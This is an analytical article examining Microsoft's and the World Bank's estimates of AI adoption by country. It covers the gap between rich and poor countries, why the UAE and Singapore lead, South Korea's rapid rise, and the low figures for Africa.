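| Ireland | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| New Zealand | 37.6% | 41.2% |
| Canada | 33.5% | 31.6% |
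| Denmark | 26.6% | 42.4% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.9% |
| Lithuania | 21.0% | 46.3% |
| Greece | 17.7% | 33.5% |

Liu and colleagues publish the share of internet users who use ChatGPT in each of 30 economies, and Microsoft has estimates for 23 of these. The rank correlation between the two sources is 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It rises to 0.66 without Lithuania, which is second of the 23 in the World Bank's data and second from last in Microsoft's. All of these countries have fairly high AI use, so the agreement would probably be stronger across the whole world, where the differences are larger.

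It isn't clear which source is right about Lithuania or Denmark. Liu and colleagues warn that VPNs can distort the figures for small economies, because Semrush locates visitors by internet address. Microsoft blends its figures with the global average, which could make them too low if most Danes or Lithuanians opt out of telemetry.

The World Bank's list also casts doubt on Microsoft's ranking of the United Arab Emirates first. Liu and colleagues rank the 30 economies by monthly ChatGPT visits per internet user, from 5.7 in Singapore to 2.3 in Greece, and the Emirates are not among them. If 59.4% of Emirati internet users had used ChatGPT about 8 times a month, the average for users in high-income countries, the Emirates would have come second with 4.8 visits per internet user. To miss the list, those users would have had to visit less than half as often. Alternatively, many Emiratis may use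 other chatbots, Semrush may miss their visits, or Microsoft's estimate may be too high.

France, Spain and the United Kingdom are also missing from the list, although Microsoft ranks all three in its top eight. The United States is 25th on the list, so Americans visited ChatGPT more often per internet user than people in several countries that are well ahead of them in Microsoft's ranking.

### The comparisons that Microsoft made

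Misra and colleagues point out that their top five countries are all in the top 20 of several other AI indices, including the Oxford Government AI Readiness Index. But that index measures how prepared governments are, so a country can score well on it without many people using a chatbot.

They also compare their ranking with the original 2024 World Bank study by Liu and Wang, also called *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*. They find that the two rankings agree about Singapore, Canada and the United States but not about some small economies, such as Suriname, which was near the top of the World Bank's ranking. They suggest that a few heavy users may have inflated the traffic there. That may be true, but they can't show it with their own data, because their figure for Suriname is a pooled estimate.

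Misra and colleagues' last check is Google Trends, which tracks how popular a search term is in each country relative to all searches there. They name Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as countries with exceptionally high interest in ChatGPT, and say this supports their finding that internet users in many developing countries are enthusiastic about AI. But Sri Lanka and Peru don't fit, because AI use among their connected populations is below average in the paper's table. It is 12% in Sri Lanka, which has an AI User Share of 6.2%, and 16% in Peru.

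The check has other weaknesses. People who open the ChatGPT app don't need to search for it, so searches may be more common where fewer people have the app. The Google Trends link in the paper's references covers a single day and the misspelled term "chatgp". The researchers may have used a different search, but this is the only one a reader can repeat.

### Growth by country

The measurements agree most closely on where use is growing fastest. Liu and colleagues list the 30 economies with the most ChatGPT visits in April 2025, along with their visits a year earlier. Worldwide, visits slightly more than doubled. They grew most in Thailand (4.2 times as many visits), South Korea (3.9), Vietnam (3.5), Turkey (3.1), Japan (2.9) and Russia (2.9).

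All six are among the 15 economies where Microsoft found the fastest growth in AI use between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. None of the other 24 is, although Taiwan came very close to Russia in the World Bank's data. The periods do not overlap, so the two sources did not measure the same growth. But a match this close is very unlikely to be chance, and the sources get their data in different ways. Microsoft seems to be detecting real differences in how quickly countries are taking up AI.

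### Levels, ranks and changes over time

Microsoft's estimates of the level of AI use are the least reliable part of its data. Its global figure is best treated as a minimum. If OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users were all different people of working age, they would make up 23% of the world's working-age population, more than the 18.8% Microsoft reports for all AI services. Its figure for China is probably too low as well. In May 2025, about 31% of the AI visits that Semrush recorded there went to Doubao, Kimi and Tencent's Yuanbao, none of which Microsoft counts, although Semrush's coverage of China is limited. For the poorest countries, the comparison with web traffic suggests that Microsoft's estimates may be several times too high, so there is little evidence for a statement such as "7% of Congolese adults use AI".

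Ranks are useful for separating countries that are far apart. Singapore, for example, is clearly ahead of Greece in both sources. But small differences mean almost nothing. In Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter of 2026, the United States, Denmark, Germany and Poland ranked 21st to 24th, with figures between 31.3% and 31.0%. In the World Bank's data, which doesn't include Germany, Denmark is far ahead of the United States and Poland.

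Microsoft's figures are most useful for showing changes over time, if the changes are large and the country has its own estimate. South Korea's rise from 25.9% to 40.6% in about a year is too big to be noise, and the earlier growth in ChatGPT visits makes it more believable. A change of a few tenths of a point between two editions could come from an adjustment to the method or a change in the global average. Even large increases are better evidence that adoption rose than of how fast it rose, since Microsoft's world total has grown much more slowly than ChatGPT's user count.

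## Is the gap between richer and poorer countries widening?

The gap is widening in percentage points but has barely changed as a ratio. In the first half of 2025, people in the Global North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the Global South. A year later they were 1.78 times as likely.

| Period | Gap | North ÷ South | Rise in the North | Rise in the South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
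| First half of 2025 | 9.8 points | 1.75 | – | – |
| Second half of 2025 | 10.6 points | 1.75 | 1.8 points (7.9%) | 1.0 point (7.6%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 12.1 points | 1.79 | 2.8 points (11.3%) | 1.3 points (9.2%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.6 points | 1.78 | 1.3 points (4.7%) | 0.8 points (5.2%) |

The percentages in brackets show growth from the previous period. The periods differ in length, so these percentages are comparable only within a row, between the North and the South.

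Microsoft's January claim that adoption in the North grew "nearly twice as fast" was true only in percentage points. In May Microsoft wrote "more than twice as fast", comparing a rise of 2.8 percentage points with one of 1.3, and this time the North also grew faster in relative terms. The South then grew slightly faster in the second quarter, according to averages reported by RYT9. Microsoft rounds its averages to one decimal place, which could explain the South's slight lead in that quarter but not the rise in the ratio of Northern to Southern adoption at the start of 2026.

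### When to use points and when to use the ratio

The gap in percentage points is the right measure of how many people are missing out. Of every 1,000 working-age people, 288 in the North and 162 in the South used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The difference, 126 people, was up from 98 a year earlier, even though the ratio between the two rates held steady.

The ratio is better for comparing speed, because a gain of one percentage point is proportionally larger where adoption is low. In late 2025, it would have been growth of less than 2% in the United Arab Emirates and almost 20% in Cambodia. Countries with high adoption can therefore lead a ranking by points gained even when their percentage growth is slow.

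Microsoft has used both measures without pointing out the difference. In November 2025 it described AI use in the North as "roughly double" that in the South, which is a ratio. In January it ranked countries by points gained and noted that the top ten were all high-income economies. In May it ranked them by relative growth, and the list included Thailand, Mongolia, Laos and Turkey. By points, the ten largest increases in the first quarter of 2026 were again all in high-income economies, though someone comparing the two editions could conclude that momentum had moved from rich countries to middle-income countries in Asia.

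A ratio also depends on whether it compares users or non-users, and the gap has widened if it compares non-users. People in the South were 1.13 times as likely as people in the North to be non-users of AI in early 2025, and 1.18 times as likely in the second quarter of 2026.

### Why a gap in points can widen before it closes

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up as the technology becomes familiar, and slows again when few non-users remain. If two groups follow the same curve but one starts later, the gap between them grows while the earlier group is on the steep part of the curve and shrinks once that group reaches the top.

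In this invented example, both groups go from 10% to 18%, 30%, 45%, 60% and so on, but the second group is two years behind.

| Year | Leaders | Followers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 27 points | 2.5 |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 2.0 |
| 4 | 72% | 45% | 27 points | 1.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 1.3 |

A widening gap in percentage points is therefore to be expected at this stage, even if the South eventually catches up completely. But the ratio falls every year in the example, and it has not fallen in Microsoft's data.

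The logistic curve, the usual formula for this kind of growth, can be used to estimate how far the ratio of the North's usage rate to the South's would have fallen if the South were following the same curve with a fixed delay. On a logistic curve that ends with everyone using AI, the number of users per non-user grows at a constant rate, so the North's number would stay a constant multiple of the South's. In the first half of 2025 the North had 0.297 users per non-user and the South had 0.151, a multiple of 1.97. By the second quarter of 2026 the North had 0.404. Dividing by 1.97 gives 0.205 for the South, which means 17.0% of its working-age people would be using AI and the ratio of the two usage rates would be 1.69. The South's actual usage rate was 16.2%.

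The Global South is 0.8 percentage points below where it would be if it were simply following the North's path with a delay. AI use there may be growing more slowly, or it may level off at a lower level, since about a third of the South's people are not online. China is also a major reason for the shortfall.

The South is roughly three years behind the North in AI adoption. The North was at 22.9% in the first half of 2025, and the South will reach that level in mid-2028 if it keeps gaining 0.8 percentage points a quarter.

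### Where the users live

The Global South has a lower rate of use than the Global North but about four fifths of the world's working-age people. In the second quarter of 2026, the South therefore accounted for about 12.9 points of the 18.8% world average, and the North for 5.9. Roughly two thirds of the estimated users, some 680 million people, live in the South, compared with about 315 million in the North. The South has also gained about 130 million users since the first half of 2025, twice as many as the North, while the gap between their rates of use, in percentage points, has grown by more than a quarter.

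Two thirds may be too high, because Microsoft probably overestimates use in the poorest countries. Liu and colleagues estimate from web traffic that only 42% of ChatGPT's users were outside high-income countries in April 2025. Adding the roughly 150 million AI users that Microsoft estimates are in China, where ChatGPT is not offered, raises the share to about 54%, so most users would still be in poorer countries.

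China and India strongly influence the South's average. Misra and colleagues estimated that 20% of China's working-age people amounted to more than 195 million users, which implies a working-age population of about 975 million. India's is about the same size. Each country has nearly a quarter of the South's 4.2 billion working-age people, so together they count almost as much in the average as all the other countries in the group.

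| Group | Part of the South's working-age population | Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23% | 16.3% | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| India | 23% | 15.7% | 17.6% | 12.1% |
| Rest of the South | 54% | about 12.5% | about 14.0% | about 12.5% |
| Global North | – | 24.7% | 27.5% | 11.3% |

Subtracting China and India from the South's average gives the figures for the rest of the South. These figures are valid only if Microsoft counts China in the South, as its averages imply.

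AI adoption in China barely changed in the first quarter of 2026, while India and the rest of the South both grew slightly faster than the North in relative terms. Without China, the ratio of North to South falls from 1.85 in the first half of 2025 to 1.84 and then 1.82. A fall is expected if the South is following the same curve later, but this one is only about half as large as a fixed delay would produce. The gap without China still widens, from 10.5 to 12.4 percentage points. If China had grown as fast as its group in the first quarter of 2026, the published gap would have been about 11.7 points instead of 12.1.

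The one clear rise in the ratio depends on China's figure, which is among the least reliable in the dataset. Microsoft has limited telemetry in part of China and did not include Doubao or several other popular Chinese chatbots in its original list of services. If people in China were switching to those chatbots, Microsoft's figure would stay flat even as AI use grew. The rise in the ratio is therefore poor evidence that developing countries in general are falling further behind.

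AI use also varies a lot within each group. Jordan, where GDP per person is about $4,500, had an AI User Share of 29.7% in the first quarter of 2026, nearly the same as Italy's 30.2% and well above Japan's 22.5%.

### How much of the gap goes with electricity, internet access and skills

Microsoft attributes the widening divide to limited access to electricity, the internet and digital skills in the Global South. The May edition of its report includes figures for all three, which can be used to break down the 12.1-point gap in the first quarter of 2026.

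In the North, 70.1% of people have digital skills and 27.5% use AI, so about 39% of those with skills use it. In the South, 48.2% have skills and 15.4% use AI, or about 32% of those with skills. If skilled people in the South used AI at the North's rate, 18.9% of people there would use it, which would close 3.5 points of the 12.1-point gap. The other 8.6 points correspond to the South's smaller share of people with digital skills.

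The same calculation can be repeated for each earlier stage, because people need electricity to get online and usually need to be online to learn digital skills.

| Stage | North | South | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 2.6 points |
| Are online, among people with electricity | 91.8% | 73.9% | 4.9 points |
| Have digital skills, among people online | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.1 points |
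| Use AI, among people with digital skills | 39.2% | 32.0% | 3.5 points |

The difference in skills between North and South mostly reflects a difference in internet use, and it is small among people who are online. The largest part of the 12.1-point gap is associated with people in the South who have electricity but don't use the internet. This group includes people who have no signal, can't afford data or see no reason to go online.

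The split depends on the order of the calculation, and neither order is more correct. Raising the South's skills to the North's level first, while keeping the South's lower rate of AI use, gives 7.0 points for skills and 5.1 for use, instead of 8.6 and 3.5.

The definition of the skills figures matters more. Microsoft's chart presents them as shares of the population, but its source note describes the data as covering "internet users". If 70.1% and 48.2% are shares of internet users, then only 63% of people in the North and 32% in the South have digital skills. Of those people, about 44% in the North and 49% in the South would be using AI. Because use among skilled people would then be higher in the South, differences in access and skills would explain more than the whole gap.

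### Why the split does not prove a cause

The split in the table only shows which differences occur together, so it does not predict that connecting the South to the internet would close 4.9 points of the gap. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) comes close to that reading when it reports that the divide "stems from" unequal access to connectivity, skills and electricity.

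Some of the connection between internet access and AI use comes from Microsoft's formula, which includes computers per person, since countries with few computers also tend to have fewer people online. Richer countries also have better networks, along with more office jobs, more schooling and more people who can pay for a subscription. Any of these other differences could raise AI use regardless of the network.

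People who come online later may also use AI at a different rate from those already online, which the split does not account for. Misra and colleagues recommend investing in internet access to raise AI use, but they acknowledge that new users may have weaker skills or poorer connections, which could slow adoption.

Countries with similar internet access can differ widely in AI use. Almost everyone in Qatar and Kuwait is online, yet Qatar's AI User Share was 41.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and Kuwait's was 21.1%. That difference of nearly 21 points is larger than the gap between the Global North and the Global South.

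Poor access may explain why the gap exists, but Microsoft's figures aren't enough to show that it made the gap widen. The May edition has only one set of numbers for electricity, internet access and skills, mostly from 2024 or earlier, and explaining a change would take at least two. Access in the South may well have improved while the gap in percentage points grew. The group averages also don't capture the more specific barriers within Africa, where use is lowest.

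### What the gap could mean for incomes

Economists disagree about whether AI will widen the income gap between countries, mostly because they differ on what will happen by default. In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned that wealthy nations would probably get most of the gains unless governments acted to close gaps in basic needs and technical knowledge. The UNDP drew a comparison with the "Great Divergence" of the industrial revolution, when many Western economies modernised quickly and others fell behind (Khabarsewa, *AI’s impact could worsen gaps between world’s rich and poor*, 2025).

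The World Bank is more hopeful. It published its *World Development Report 2026* in August, and the announcement, the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), suggests that AI could help developing countries achieve in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred. The main evidence is a comparison of jobs:

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
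|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Jobs at risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |

The share of jobs that could benefit from AI is almost as high in developing countries as in high-income countries, while the share at risk is less than a third as high. Developing countries have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for each job at risk, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. On this view, a poorer country can gain a lot from tools that help nurses or farmers make better decisions, with less disruption than a rich country would face.

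These figures describe AI's potential effect on existing jobs, not its current effect. The two groups of countries have similar potential, at 16.2% and 18.7%, but use AI at very different rates, and AI can't help workers who have no access to it. Automation can put people out of work, but it also lets an economy produce more with the same number of workers. Rich countries have more work that AI can take over, so they could have both the larger disruption and the larger rise in average income. The World Bank's announcement gives no estimate of the effect on incomes in either group.

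In August, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline" and said that developing economies don't need large models or big data centers to benefit. Two months earlier, Gill had warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries if developing economies lack the right conditions, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). The bank's economists noted at the time that developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-center capacity, and that the 24 poorest have less than 0.1%.

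These statements are compatible, because in both the outcome depends on power, connectivity and skills. But they differ on how much local computing matters. A teacher in Malawi can use a chatbot that runs in another country, so a lack of data centers doesn't have to prevent ordinary use. That lack matters more to a company or government that wants to train a model on local data or keep sensitive records in the country. The case for optimism therefore depends on cheap tools that people can adapt to local needs. The World Bank acknowledges that many projects using such tools are still pilots and that it is hard to know which ones work.

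Incomes will also depend on what people do with AI, which AI User Share does not measure. The World Bank post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026, compares businesses instead. About 23% of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, against 43% in the United States. The US rate is nearly 1.9 times India's, close to the ratio of 1.8 in Microsoft's figures for the first quarter. But the gap is wider for advanced applications, and the Indian figure leaves out the informal businesses where most Indians work. The bank expects access to AI to spread faster than productive use in countries without reliable infrastructure, well-organised data and capable management. If so, the gap in users could close well before the gap in economic benefits does.

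## Why do the UAE and Singapore lead while the United States ranks lower?

Nobody has shown why the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore use AI so much more than other countries. Wealth alone doesn't explain it, since many rich countries have half their rate of use. Microsoft credits the UAE's early AI policies but gives little evidence that they caused the high use. City life and office jobs probably contribute, and Microsoft's method may exaggerate both countries' lead.

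| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Latest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 1 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 2 |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% | 3 |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 4 |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 5 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 12 |
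| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 21 |

The second-quarter figures are those in البيان.

The UAE was less than a point ahead of Singapore in early 2025 and is now 9 points ahead. Singapore gained 5.7 points over the year, less than the United States' 6.7. The American rank went from 23rd to 24th and then to 21st, where it has stayed.

The UAE and Singapore have small populations. Together they have roughly 9 million AI users, while a third of working-age Americans is about 73 million people.

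### National income

AI use rises with GDP per person worldwide, and Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83. But that correlation comes mostly from the difference between rich and poor countries. Among the 20 economies in their table with a GDP per person above $40,000, the correlation is −0.04, so income does not explain which rich countries use AI most.

Countries with almost the same income can be far apart:

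| Economy | GDP per person | AI User Share, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | $49,041 | 59.4% |
| United Kingdom | $49,464 | 36.4% |
| New Zealand | $48,281 | 37.6% |
| Singapore | $84,734 | 58.6% |
| United States | $82,769 | 26.3% |
| Norway | $87,925 | 45.3% |

Misra and colleagues call the UAE and Singapore outliers, since AI adoption in most high-income countries is between 25% and 45%. They place the United States and Denmark below the trend for their income. They list public attitudes, education, the use of AI at work and regulation as possible reasons but do not test any of them.

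### Microsoft's explanation for the UAE

Microsoft argues in the January report that the UAE built its lead deliberately. In October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the UAE appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama as the world's first minister of state for AI. That year it also launched a national AI strategy covering nine sectors. Microsoft writes that by the time chatbots arrived, residents had already encountered AI in public services and had been hearing about it for years.

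Microsoft also credits the UAE's regulation. The country set up sandboxes, which let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, and created special visas for AI specialists. It chose broad principles over detailed rules. Microsoft says this approach helped build public trust in AI, and cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey in which about 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

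An early strategy is not enough to explain the lead. Canada, China and Japan also published national AI strategies in 2017, and their AI User Shares in late 2025 were 35.0%, 16.3% and 19.1%. Singapore published its first strategy only in 2019 and has the second-highest use in the world. The other countries' strategies were largely about research and industry, so the UAE's attention to public services might have made a difference. Microsoft's usage data start in late 2024, too late to determine whether AI use in the UAE rose after any of these policies.

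Trust does not explain the ranking well either. Microsoft writes that trust in Western Europe averages the same as in the United States, yet in late 2025 AI adoption was above 41% in Ireland, France and Spain, compared with 28.3% in the United States.

Trust and use seem to go together within the United States. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reports that more than half of urban respondents expect AI to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural respondents, and that people in cities use AI more. But using a chatbot may make people trust AI, and the survey, from 2025, cannot show which came first.

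The sandboxes and visas are even less likely to matter much. A sandbox helps companies launch products, but most of the services Microsoft counts are foreign chatbots that anyone can open in a browser. Visas for AI specialists affect too few people to change a national percentage much.

Microsoft explains Singapore's lead only in general terms, grouping it with the UAE, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain as countries that invested early in digital infrastructure, AI training and government use of AI. Singapore's second national AI strategy, from December 2023, aimed to expand its AI workforce to 15,000 specialists. That is less than half a percent of the working-age population, so it cannot directly account for an adoption rate above 60%.

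### Microsoft's business in the UAE

Microsoft has a large financial interest in the UAE, which it praises. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the month its researchers published their ranking, it put its total spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, much of it for data centers.

Microsoft also trains people in the UAE and aims to teach AI skills to one million learners by 2027, including more than 250,000 students and educators and over 55,000 government employees (Aletihad, 2026). According to the same article, Microsoft projects that it and its partners will contribute $74.4 billion to the UAE's economy and support more than 152,000 jobs "in the coming years". A company's forecast of its own benefits is weak evidence, but it shows how much Microsoft has at stake in the country.

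Nothing suggests that Microsoft altered the UAE's figure, and the published formula is the same for every country. Microsoft's explanation for the high ranking deserves more suspicion than the figure, because it praises the policies of a government that Microsoft works with. Three of the four sources Microsoft cites for this explanation are pages on the UAE government's website, and the fourth is the Edelman survey. A press release on Zawya likewise attributes the first-quarter figure to "sustained, long-term investment" in infrastructure, skills and governance. Neither document discusses whether the UAE's unusual population could be part of the reason.

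Microsoft's presence may also have raised AI use directly. Training tens of thousands of officials should create some new users, and employers that buy Microsoft's software often get Copilot with it.

### Cities, young adults and office jobs

Singapore is a single city, and most people in the UAE live in a few large ones. The United States has a big rural population that uses AI much less. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) attributes the low American ranking partly to this divide. AI User Share averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones.

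The gap between metropolitan and other counties explains very little of the United States' ranking, because most Americans live in metropolitan counties. If the whole country had used AI at the metropolitan rate, the national figure would have been 32.9% in early 2026 instead of 31.3%, and the United States would have ranked 19th instead of 21st.

American cities are also well behind the leaders. Fortune (2026) reports that the District of Columbia, which is entirely urban, has the highest U.S. rate, at 40.6%. If it were a country, it would have ranked 11th in the first quarter, almost 23 points below Singapore. Maryland, the leading state at 36.5%, would have ranked 17th. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, the highest rate is almost 40%, according to Axios.

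Living near the companies that build AI also makes little difference. AI adoption is 34.1% in California, where most of the leading models are made, and 35.4% in Texas. Juan Lavista Ferres told Fortune that this was a surprise.

Age and occupation may matter more than city life. In the county estimates by Misra and colleagues, AI use is more than three times as high in the counties with the largest shares of 18- to 24-year-olds as in those with the smallest. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, 13 of the 15 with the highest AI use are in the top 5% for their share of young adults, and many have a college nearby. Microsoft writes that use in some college towns rivals the highest rates in the world. The statistical model behind the county estimates uses age to fill in counties with little data, so it partly builds in the pattern there. But young adults also report more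 AI use in surveys.

Misra and colleagues find more AI use in counties where more people work in professional services, information, health care and finance, and less where more people work in manufacturing, agriculture, construction and mining. These differences remain after they adjust for age, income and how urban a county is.

This could help explain Singapore's high rank, since it is a financial center with almost no farming or mining. The UAE's rank is harder to explain this way. Roughly nine in ten of its residents are foreign nationals, most of whom moved there for their own job or a relative's. They include many bankers, engineers and consultants, but also a very large number of builders, drivers and domestic workers.

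A large migrant population does not seem to be enough to produce high AI use. The neighboring Gulf states of Qatar and Kuwait are also small, rich and urban, with migrant majorities, but both have far lower AI use than the UAE, and Kuwait's rate is only about half of Qatar's. Differences in the jobs migrants do could account for some of this, but nobody has compared them.

### How the method treats small international hubs

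Microsoft's method relies on the number of computers per working-age resident, which visitors can inflate. A consultant who brings a laptop to Dubai, or a Malaysian who commutes to Singapore, can add a device to the count without adding a resident. The effect is small in a country as large as the United States but could be considerable in a small country with many visitors and commuters.

The lab's researchers check for this problem in their county estimates by flagging places with unusually many devices for their population or unreliable location data. They replaced the figures for 268 of 3,143 counties with simpler estimates based on age and state. They do not mention a similar check in their method for countries.

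Unequal device ownership could also cause errors. Suppose half of a country's workers are professionals with two devices each and the other half are laborers with none. The average is one device per person, the same as in a country where everyone has one. If 40% of Windows users use AI, the formula gives both countries the same adoption rate, even though only 20% of people in the unequal country use AI on a computer. The UAE's mix of professionals and manual workers makes this error more likely there than in Norway.

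The table illustrates how much the adjustments could matter. It uses invented device factors and mobile ratios to calculate the share of Windows users who would have to use AI for the formula to produce the UAE's published figure of 70.1%.

| Device factor | Mobile ratio | Windows users who would have to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 19% |

If the device factor and mobile ratio were both 1, the American figure of 31.3% would mean that 17% of Windows users in the United States use AI. With the same values for the UAE, its Windows users would be more than two and a half times as likely to use AI as American Windows users. But with the values in the last row, they would be only slightly more likely, and nearly all of the difference between the two countries' figures would come from the adjustments.

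A device factor of 1.5 is possible only if the lab does not cap the factor at 1, and its paper is unclear on whether it does. Misra and colleagues do not publish the actual values for any country, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the UAE's lead comes from people's behavior.

The evidence for Singapore's high rank is stronger, because it also leads in the World Bank's web traffic data. The UAE was missing from the bank's 2025 list of the heaviest ChatGPT users, but Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* reports that the bank's 2026 development report places it in the top ten. The UAE very probably has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world, but it is much less certain that the rate is 73%, or that it is higher than Singapore's.

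### South Korea's rise

South Korea is a better test of what raises AI use because its figure rose from 25.9% to 40.6% in about a year, while Microsoft was measuring it. The country moved from 25th place to 12th.

South Korea's AI User Share rose far more than those of economies that started from a similar level. In the first half of 2025, 11 other economies, including the United States, Germany, Poland, Taiwan and Italy, had shares within a percentage point of South Korea's. By the first quarter of 2026, they had gained between 3.4 and 5.4 points, while South Korea had gained 11.2.

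Microsoft proposes three causes: government policy, better Korean in OpenAI's models and a craze for AI-made pictures.

The policy explanation has the weakest support. Microsoft cites a national AI committee that the government reorganized in September 2025, the AI Basic Act, and plans for more AI-focused science high schools, but it does not explain how any of these would bring in millions of users within months. It also describes the AI Basic Act as part of a burst of activity between July and November 2025, although parliament passed the act in December 2024 and it took effect in January 2026.

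The craze began when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT at the end of March 2025. In April, Koreans filled social media with pictures of themselves in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. Microsoft writes that the craze brought in millions of first-time users and that many of them stayed, but it doesn't publish the supporting data. The craze may partly explain the jump in South Korean ChatGPT visits that the World Bank found, because the World Bank's comparison ends in April 2025.

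The average for the first half of 2025 includes months before the craze, so new users from April could also have raised the second-half figure. But they cannot explain why South Korea gained another 9.9 points in the first half of 2026.

Better models fit the dates more closely. On questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point and dates its release to all users to April 2025. But OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and gave free users limited access then. Microsoft may have confused the model with its image generator in the January report, and a chart in the May edition gives August 2024 instead. GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

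AI use grew at different speeds around the world during this time, so South Korea's gains mean more when set beside the world's.

| Change | South Korea | World | South Korea ÷ world | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to first half of 2025 | about 9 points | about 3 points | about 3 | Image generator |
| To second half of 2025 | 4.8 points | 1.2 points | 4.0 | GPT-5, new AI committee |
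| To first quarter of 2026 | 6.4 points | 1.5 points | 4.3 | GPT-5.2, AI Basic Act takes effect |
| To second quarter of 2026 | 3.5 points | 1.0 point | 3.5 | |

The first row is approximate. It relies on Microsoft's statements that AI use had grown by 81.4% in South Korea and 35% worldwide since October 2024.

South Korea gained three to four times as many points as the world in every period. This steady pattern points to a lasting cause, because a single event would have produced one large jump and then a return to normal. The pattern was also present before GPT-5 and the policies of late 2025. Models that improved at Korean with each release could have caused it, as could lasting features of the country such as fast internet connections, a competitive school system or a habit of taking up new technology early.

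The language explanation also has to account for the countries that did not surge. GPT-5 came out everywhere at about the same time. Finland, Bulgaria, Poland and the Czech Republic started at about South Korea's level and have languages with fewer speakers than Korean, but each gained less than 5 points by early 2026. Perhaps the models were already good at those languages or improved less in them. Microsoft provides no scores that would show whether either is true.

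### Japan and the role of language

Japan's AI User Share rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in the first quarter of 2026, and its rank rose from 56th to 48th. The share reached 24.7% in the second quarter, 凤凰网 reports. In the May edition, Microsoft writes that Japan's share grew more than three times as fast as the world's in the first quarter. But by Microsoft's own figures, the share rose 3.4 points in Japan and 1.5 points worldwide, which is a little over twice as fast.

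Microsoft again gives better language ability as a major reason. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese. GPT-4o narrowed the gap from 20 points to 9. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

These scores may help explain why use rose in Japan, but they do not explain why it is still low. GPT-5 scores at least as high on this test in Japanese as in English, but Japan's rate is 8 points below the US rate. Exam scores may not reflect problems that matter in ordinary use, such as an unnatural tone in a business email. People may also need time to notice that a tool they once dismissed has improved.

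Early models worked best in English, which may have given some of today's leaders a head start. English is the main working language in Singapore and is common in business in the UAE. Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also rank near the top, and most Norwegians and Dutch people speak English well. But France and Spain rank above New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the United States ranks behind all of them.

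## Why is AI use below 10% in most of Africa?

The main reason is probably that most people in sub-Saharan Africa do not use the internet. Cost, skills and language matter too, but nobody has good measurements of how much. The 10% figure is also uncertain, because AI use has not been estimated separately for most African countries.

The figure comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said "Most of Africa's below 10%" on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. GZERO Media, which runs the panel series in partnership with Microsoft, published the remark. It was correct by Microsoft's figures at the time, but by the May edition most African countries were above 10%, though many only just.

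### How many countries are below 10%

Microsoft's January report covers 46 African economies and estimates that AI use is below 10% in 33 of them. (The eight missing countries each have fewer than 2 million people.) But 29 of those 33 have one of four pooled estimates, such as the 9.3% that Nigeria and Ghana share. Of the 17 African countries with their own estimates, only Lesotho, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Rwanda are below 10%.

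| African economies | Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate, above 10% | 13 | 13 |
| Own estimate, below 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Pooled estimate, above 10% | 0 | 16 |
| Pooled estimate, below 10% | 29 | 13 |

In the first quarter of 2026, the estimate of AI use in West Africa rose from 9.3% to 10.1%, and the estimate for Angola, Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique rose from 9.7% to 10.9%. Those two small changes moved 16 countries above 10%. The share of Africa's people living in countries below 10% fell from about three quarters in the January figures to about two fifths in the May figures.

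Smith's broader point does not depend on the threshold. South Africa, at 23.1%, is the only African country on the list above the world average of 17.8%. Namibia is next at 15.1%.

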